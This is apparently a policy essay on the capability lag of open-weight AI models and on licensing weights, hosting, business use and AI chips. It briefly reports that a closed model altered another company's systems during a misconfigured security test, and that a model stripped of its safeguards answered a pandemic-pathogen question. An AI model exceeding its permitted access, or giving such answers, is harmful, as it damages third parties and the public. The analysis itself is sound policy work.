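Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, few enough to run on the same gaming card. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a score of 144.9 for it on the Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which came out ten months before Qwen 3.5 Flash. This suggests that the lag was still near the upper end of Epoch's range. The check is rough because it uses one model, whose score has a margin of error of several points, and because Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, which may differ from a compressed copy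 running at home.

### The lag to any open-weight model

There is much more evidence on open-weight models of any size. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous because an open-weight model could count as caught up with a somewhat lower score. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so open-weight models apparently fell slightly further behind.

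The measured lag also depends on the date. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

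Open-weight models are further behind on hacking, the skill that prompted much of the concern about Mythos. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports that lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

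The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar lag in its own tests in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and on the networks it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also examined GLM-5.2 and judged it "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

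In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach this level. Its weights had come out about five months after Mythos 5 launched.

### Is the real gap larger?

Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes small and open-weight models look better relative to others than they are if their developers do more of it. Epoch raised this problem in both of its studies. Private benchmarks are harder to tune for because their questions are not public. Ihle (2026) compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, but only 4 to 6 on the public ones.

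Nathan Lambert suggests in his newsletter Interconnects that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks in order to appear right behind the American leaders. He thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this alone. The private tests may also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original.

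Tests based on real work give mixed results. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled fairly well. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Eleven tasks from one office can't settle the matter, but the private benchmarks make it likely that the usual figure of about four months is too short, perhaps by half.

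None of these comparisons accounts for the limits of a home computer. An AI agent works through long tasks on its own, reading files, running programs and retrying when something fails. Its cache grows with everything it reads. Epoch AI calculated that 20,000 tokens would need a cache of about 16 GB instead of 7 GB. A 32-billion-parameter model leaves only about 13 GB free on a 32 GB card, so the model could not handle that much text without further compression. It also could not run two 8,000-token jobs at once. Some techniques shrink the cache, so these limits are not absolute.

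Time is another constraint. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network. If a home card processed 1,000 input and output tokens a second, one attempt could take 28 hours. AISI made ten attempts with most models, which could take a single card nearly 12 days, while a data centre could run all ten at once. So a person with one card can do some of what a hosted agent does, but more slowly and with a weaker model.

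People who need more than consumer hardware offers can rent it. AISI estimated that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46 at the developer's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched.

A model that is months behind may also be good enough to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It identified the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. A closed model could have done the same half a year earlier, but the attacks would still threaten Firefox users.

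### Fable 5 on a laptop

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (June 2026), Pateder tried to estimate when a model as good as Fable 5 would run on an ordinary laptop. The forecast extrapolates trends in Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores for the best models overall, the best open-weight models, and models small enough for a laptop. It assumes that open-weight models stay about four months behind the best models.

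The forecast also assumes that laptops don't improve. It covers the kind of laptop that $1,000 bought in 2026, with separate dates for more expensive ones with more memory. Pateder considers this cautious, since laptops will probably get better. But the forecast is for benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, which could mean 2030 for some tasks.

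This is much later than Epoch's measurement for gaming cards would imply. If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, a model with Fable 5's scores should fit on a 32 GB card by about June 2027. A cheap laptop has less memory and shares it with the owner's other programs. If 10 GB were free for weights, the laptop could hold about 18 billion parameters.

The least certain assumption is that models of this size will keep improving at the same rate. Distillation has produced large gains so far, but there must be some limit to how much knowledge and skill fit into 10 GB, and nobody knows where it is. If small models reach that limit before they reach Fable 5's level, people will have to wait for laptops with more memory. But DeepSeek took only four months to get nearly the same science score with 8 billion parameters as with 32 billion, so small models could also reach Fable 5's level before 2029.

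### What the lag means for a licence

Even if the Commerce Department had kept its licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a foreign company with enough computing power could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November and got similar results on many tasks without a licence. The requirement would still have denied the company those two products, but not most of what they could do. The lag before similar models can be downloaded therefore limits how long a rule fixed to one level of capability can keep anyone from having it.

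Which lag matters depends on whom the licence is meant to stop. A criminal group or an intelligence agency can buy or rent sixteen graphics cards, so a licence aimed at them works only until an open-weight model of any size catches up, which has recently taken about five months for hacking. A licence meant to keep a capability from millions of private individuals lasts longer, because most of them cannot run a model with that capability until one fits on a device they own. Until then they can use an open-weight model through a hosting company, but the company may be able to refuse them.

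AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. But defenders' fixes also have to reach users in that time, and the Firefox test shows how an attacker can exploit a delay.

A licensing rule that moves with the frontier could last beyond the lag, for as long as closed models stay ahead. A government could require a licence for any model more capable than the best open-weight one, much as the withdrawn 2025 rule on exporting weights did. Fable 5 would have needed a licence in June but not in December, when its successor, Fable 5.2, would have needed one instead. Each capability would drop out of the rule within months.

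These time limits depend on someone continuing to publish weights close to the frontier. A rule on publication might lengthen the lag if it applied to the companies that publish them, most of which are Chinese. Even then, the lag would eventually end, because the cost of training a model to any given standard keeps falling.

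## What can still be licensed after model weights are published

The day after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security. The MIT licence is a copyright notice, not a government permit, and it lets anyone copy, change or sell the work without paying. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it did not replace Mythos 5. But a foreign company that had just lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2, and the US government had no practical way to stop it.

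In mid-July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that it "seems certain" the administration will add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Americans need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to the foreign organisations on that list.

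None of the restrictions under discussion seems to have taken effect by early December. The table's first row comes from *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the next three from Lawfare, and the last from *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

| Measure | Last reported step |
|---|---|
| Entity List: DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms | A government panel approved it, but by June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing |
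| Entity List: Moonshot | Under discussion in the summer |
| Sanctions on Chinese developers | "On the table", according to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent |
| Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Under discussion in the summer |
| Promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones | A bill advanced in Congress in September |

The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, so it does not stop them from downloading that company's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of listing when it describes it as effectively banning American companies from using the models without a licence. Nor does listing prevent publication. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company still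 published GLM-5.2. Listing can hurt a developer by making chips harder to buy, and it may frighten off some customers.

Sanctions could go further by forbidding all dealings with a company, including paying for its hosted models. They would be harder to apply to a free download, because the law behind them exempts "informational materials", and published weights arguably fit that description at least as well as a chatbot's answers do.

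### The exemption for published material

American export rules don't apply to most software and technology that is already public. Section 734.7 of the regulations treats something as "published" if anyone can get it and nothing restricts them from passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exemption depends on how available the material is, regardless of what it can do, so even a very dangerous model could qualify.

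*The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the 2025 rule on model weights kept this exemption. The Commerce Department had judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. The department never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026. The removal appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mostly about chips.

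The department could probably narrow the exemption without a new law, as it did for encryption. From 2000, people who published encryption source code had to notify the government, although since 2021 this has applied only to non-standard encryption. If people who published weights had a similar duty, officials would learn that a model was out, but the duty would not stop anyone from publishing one.

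The condition about passing material on may also matter more than it used to. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* notes that Kimi and the French company Mistral have placed restrictions on some of their models. If a developer limits who may redistribute the files, the files may not count as published. An American developer that sets such limits out of caution could therefore have less protection under export law than one that gives its model away with no conditions.

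### First publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The narrowest is the developer, just before it publishes. The developer would hold the licence, and a breach would be obvious at once, because a release is public and only a few laboratories could have trained a model near the frontier. Export law already allows heavy penalties for wilful violations, with fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and a company such as Amazon or Meta would have much more to lose by defying the government.

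But this works only in the country that issues the licence. An American rule would have covered Amazon's Ergo in December, but the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot would not have applied to Washington for a licence in the summer.

The case for approval before release is the same for open and closed models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He wants mandatory reviews for both and a ban on models that fail. His examples include Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a security test that a contractor had set up wrongly. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt the new model from testing.

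It would be better to test an open model with its safeguards removed than with them in place, and to base the licensing decision on what it can do in that state. Users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so a common objection is that testing them is pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. This is not a strong reply, because the provider of a closed model can notice what a customer is doing and close the account. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a compatible approach, using a risk assessment to decide how openly a developer may release each model.

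Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board", and thinks this may be possible because China has no interest in AI-made biological weapons either. MacCarthy hoped that talks between the American and Chinese governments, due to begin in September, would be a start. He would also make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market. That gives some leverage over companies that sell hosted models, but little over those that give their weights away.

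China may be building a licence for this stage. On 16 October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list, and it now requires exporters to register before transferring any of them abroad (Ministry of Commerce of China, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Technology that is already public would stay outside the controls. The ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency that a company wanting to open-source a listed technology would get a licence automatically, more or less as soon as it applied (Xie and Huang, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

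At present this licence would be a formality, granted automatically. If the Chinese government later wanted to keep the country's best models in China, it would only have to end automatic approval. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that since June officials have discussed options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in the country.

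The Chinese draft also defines an export almost the opposite way from the American order in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated a foreigner's remote use of a hosted model as a controlled release. The Chinese draft leaves out remote use but covers installing a restricted model on computers abroad. The Chinese definition is easier to enforce because a company that installs a model for a foreign customer knows who the customer is.

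Developers may also stop publishing weights for their own reasons, a prospect raised in October by *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The evidence is mixed. Meta had stopped publishing its newest models by May, according to daily.dev, but by August it was planning to publish one again, and both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo came out late in the year. Many governments would suffer if more developers stopped publishing. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 40 language-model projects that disclose how they are building their models, 23 of which build at least partly on existing open weights. A licensing authority would benefit, however, because each developer that keeps its weights controls who can use its model, without any new law.

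### Free speech

A licence to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The argument that model weights are speech starts from Bernstein and Junger, in which appeals courts protected encryption source code. Researchers publish weights partly so others can study them. But programmers write source code for people as well as computers to read, whereas training produces billions of numbers that hardly anyone reads directly. In that respect weights are more like object code, which neither court ruled on.

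The usual safeguards for a licence on speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove its case there. An AI regulator under the same rules might have a few weeks to test a model and would need evidence that could persuade a judge. That would protect developers from the open-ended delays of the old encryption licences. But a dangerous model could also be released because the tests could not prove the danger in time.

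Courts distrust prior restraints partly because the state can usually punish harmful speech afterwards. This reason is weaker for weights, because punishing the developer would not remove the copies. By contrast, a harmless model that officials wrongly delay can still be released later.

A foreign developer like Moonshot has no obvious First Amendment right to publish in China, but Americans may have a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, an American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could make a similar argument against a ban.

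### Copying and storage

After publication, the next possible licence holders are the websites that store weights. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company. Officials could find a banned model there with a simple search, and Hugging Face would presumably remove it quickly to avoid fines.

MacCarthy relies on this when he argues that a ban could work. He says that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He is right about the most convenient sources, but people can also get the files from a foreign website, a file-sharing network or a friend. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner.

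Weights are also easier to store than to run. A compressed model with a trillion parameters fits on one portable drive. Platforms can recognise an exact copy of a banned file automatically, but fine-tuning a model or rounding its numbers changes the file enough that a simple match fails.

Export controls on open models would also require developers to check who was downloading them, which would destroy "the core of open access", according to Just Security. Every user would lose open access, but the checks would not cover people who got a copy from someone other than the developer.

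MacCarthy compares his proposed ban to laws on guns, copyright and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison with guns is weaker than it looks, because each gun the police seize leaves one fewer in circulation, while one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it. But he is probably right that a ban would push dangerous models into places that most people avoid, and where some would-be criminals would not bother to look.

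### Commercial hosting

A hosting licence would apply to companies that run models for other people. Those that offer open-weight models by name are easy to regulate because they have to advertise them, so anyone can report an unlicensed model, and because they have customers and contracts to lose. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and focusing instead on firms that provide access to models.

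Companies that only rent out computers are harder to use as gatekeepers. They know who is paying, but usually not which model the customer has installed. To find out, they would have to inspect their customers' machines, which many businesses would refuse.

How well liability for hosts would work depends on what they must do to avoid it. If they were liable for any harm a Chinese model caused, many would drop those models. Some of their customers would then move to hosts abroad, including the Chinese developers, where no American company could see what they were doing. A duty to monitor use and report attacks would probably keep more customers with hosts that American officials can question.

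Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to assess the safety of any service that could influence public opinion and file it with the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The regulator can refuse a filing, and providers generally wait for acceptance before they launch, so filing works much like a licence. Companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

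Apps that use a filed model have to display its name and filing number. Other people can notice when the number is missing, as they can with an amateur radio operator's call sign. The regulator can order an unfiled service to close, and a service aimed at the public can't easily hide.

China's rules don't apply to research or to models that a company uses only internally. Chinese developers can therefore publish weights, and millions of people can download them, without weakening the rules. The rules were mainly meant to control what chatbots tell the Chinese public, so the regulator needs to watch only the services people use. They would do little to stop someone from using a downloaded model to attack a bank.

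### Use by companies

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and reported on 20 November that it was widespread but often hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

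Thousands of firms would need a licence for business use, and some might not know it, because a supplier can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product without telling the buyer. Breaches could still come to light through audits, former employees or official questions. All three companies briefed the congressional investigators on how they used the models. Some kind of disclosure would have to come before any licence, and the committees' recommendations include a group headed "Know What Is Running".

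Fines or the loss of government contracts would probably make most companies comply, because they could switch to another model. A business can often do this by changing a few lines of software, although it may lose the work it put into fine-tuning the old model. Telephone companies had to replace physical equipment from Huawei, which took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committees' warning that Chinese models could become as hard to remove as that equipment therefore seems exaggerated.

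In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether it could be implemented. A ban on business use could be implemented, at least roughly, but the industry said in July that it would not be worth the cost.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions". More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points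 of failure. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted action against unlawful copying. Many signatories have a commercial interest, including Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who run these models.

Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. Amodei wrote that his company had never advocated a ban, and that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He thought that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Anthropic has an interest too, because it sells closed models, but a ban on its cheaper competitors would have served that interest better than Amodei's position did.

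The lobbying continued into December. On the 2nd, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

### Private use at home

Licensing home use would require each user to hold a licence. Neighbours and inspectors would not notice a computer running a model, and it uses about as much electricity as one running a game. The police would mostly discover a breach when searching a suspect's computer over some other crime. An offence of possessing a banned model would then give prosecutors an easy charge, much as India's 1933 Act did for wireless sets, but it would not help the police find the suspect.

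Heavier penalties would not make up for such a low chance of being caught. Suppose the police caught one unlicensed user in 100,000 each year and the courts fined each one $1 million. The expected fine for an unlicensed user would be $10 a year. Many people would still obey because they respect the law or don't need the banned model, but they are not the people the licence is meant to stop.

A government could therefore remove a published model from most American businesses while hardly affecting a determined private user. That might be enough if the aim were to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, since each company that switched would help, but it would be a poor way to prevent a biological attack. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.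 MacCarthy does not say whether the instructions would have worked, but banning the model at Airbnb or DoorDash would not have stopped anyone else from asking the same question at home.

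## Licensing chips and computing power

Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it on, and people can't build those at home as they did radio sets in 1923. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. To print the finest circuits, it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government with influence over these two companies and a few chip designers, such as Nvidia, can limit the supply to everyone else.

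China is trying hardest to build its own supply. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Smugglers can't copy a chip the way they could copy a model, so each chip they get into a country adds only one to the supply there. A chip licence meant to limit a country's total computing power can therefore survive a fair amount of evasion, much as a television licence can.

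Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Running them would take over 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. An official who compared the two figures would have good reason to ask where the servers were.

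### What needs a licence in December 2026

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules identify these chips mainly by a speed score, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Since October 2023, the rules have covered any chip that scores 4,800 or more, even one made for games. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China that scored just under the limit. Americans can still buy and own either card without permission.

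The government has sometimes loosened these controls. In December 2025 it began allowing sales of the H200, a powerful data-centre chip, to China, though Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026.

Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries, as long as the chips' owner was not Chinese. The rule that removed model weights from the control list on 19 November now requires data centres to get a licence before using advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one.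 In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

The rule also puts duties on chip factories. A factory that makes an advanced chip for a designer the US government has not approved must presume that the chip is restricted, and it has fewer ways to show otherwise. This makes the factory a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, and it is well placed for that role because it knows what it is making.

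Companies reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, collects reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Reportedly, data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects.

The rule has gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

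### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely, partly because they count different things. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

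Grunewald cites a report that one network of companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Nanos and colleagues give the largest estimate, saying that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each chip needs between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the power estimate, so outsiders can check only the part based on public trade statistics.

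Even the seller can struggle to trace chips after a sale. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese firms. The auditors found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the rest in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed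 was diverting them to China, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has an interest in sharing the blame, but the audit of Megaspeed suggests he is right that smuggling is hard for one company to stop alone.

Grunewald thinks that smuggled chips and rented foreign ones together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Some of this leakage was legal rental, which the November rule now restricts. The controls still constrain Chinese developers, who have to rely on Huawei's weaker chips for much of their work or go through intermediaries who could lose a shipment or go to prison.

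How well the controls work in future depends partly on whether the government wants to enforce them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and considers a middle path more likely. If the government is willing to trade chip licences away, a deal may end them rather than smuggling.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

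Some researchers and legislators want enforcement to rely partly on features built into the chips. These features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, let someone check or restrict how a chip's owner uses it.

The simplest version checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract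 the chip's key and use it in a machine near the server.

Stronger mechanisms would limit what a chip does. A chip might need a new signed permit every few months and slow down or stop without one, which would let the government withdraw an export licence after delivery. Or the chip might limit how many other chips it can exchange data with quickly, so that its owner could run a model but not train a large one.

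Location checks are the closest to being ready. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain keys for proving that they are genuine, and Huang told the Senate that the company had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software in late 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. Honest customers can use it to show where their chips are, but smugglers will not install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed to make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Permits and limits on connections would probably take years longer, because they would have to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. They would also not affect the millions of chips already sold.

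Nvidia opposes any feature that could shut a chip down remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, compared such features to the Clipper chip and argued that they would be a gift to hackers. The comparison is fair for a remote off switch, since anyone who stole the signing key could stop everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks. It is much weaker for a location check, which gives nobody control over the chip.

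Foreign customers may object to chips that the American government can track or shut down. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips made for the Chinese market contained tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. American government control over a chip gives foreigners a reason to buy something else, as it did with AT&T's encrypted Clipper phone. But few people needed that phone, and buyers of AI chips have far fewer good alternatives than phone buyers had.

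### How a compute threshold decays

Several laws decide which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the withdrawn American rule on model weights did, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

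The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and then modelled capability as

capability = k × log(training operations) + b,

where k is the benefit from more computation and b the quality of the algorithms. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. They estimated k at 0.168, so the computation needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

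At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after about 15 months and 10^24 after about 31. The export limit on encryption keys weakened because computers got cheaper, but a compute threshold weakens even if chip prices stay the same. Cheaper chips further reduce the cost of reaching the capability.

The table shows how this would affect a regulator trying to find the training run. It assumes that the run lasts 90 days on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, and that each chip runs at 40 per cent of its top speed, rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts.

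| Time from now | Operations needed | Chips | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | $140 million |
| 15 months | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $14 million |
| 31 months | 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | $1.4 million |

A 45-megawatt site needs its own arrangements with the electricity company. A 0.45-megawatt site uses about as much power as a large supermarket, and thousands of businesses could afford the rent.

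The factor of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family alone implies a factor of 4 a year and another a factor of 20, so the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 could take 20 months or 9. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of image classifiers implies a factor of about 1.7 a year, but it covers much smaller models and ends in 2019.

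The later steps may also be slower than the first. Many new techniques save a larger share of the computation in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Progress of this kind would reduce the computation needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^25 more easily than from 10^22 to 10^21. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this and assumed the same rate of progress at every scale.

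### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these included models that had set performance records. So even if the American rule on exporting weights had survived, its 10^26 threshold would have excluded most of Anthropic's new models.

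Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss strong models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret, so outsiders cannot check his comparison.

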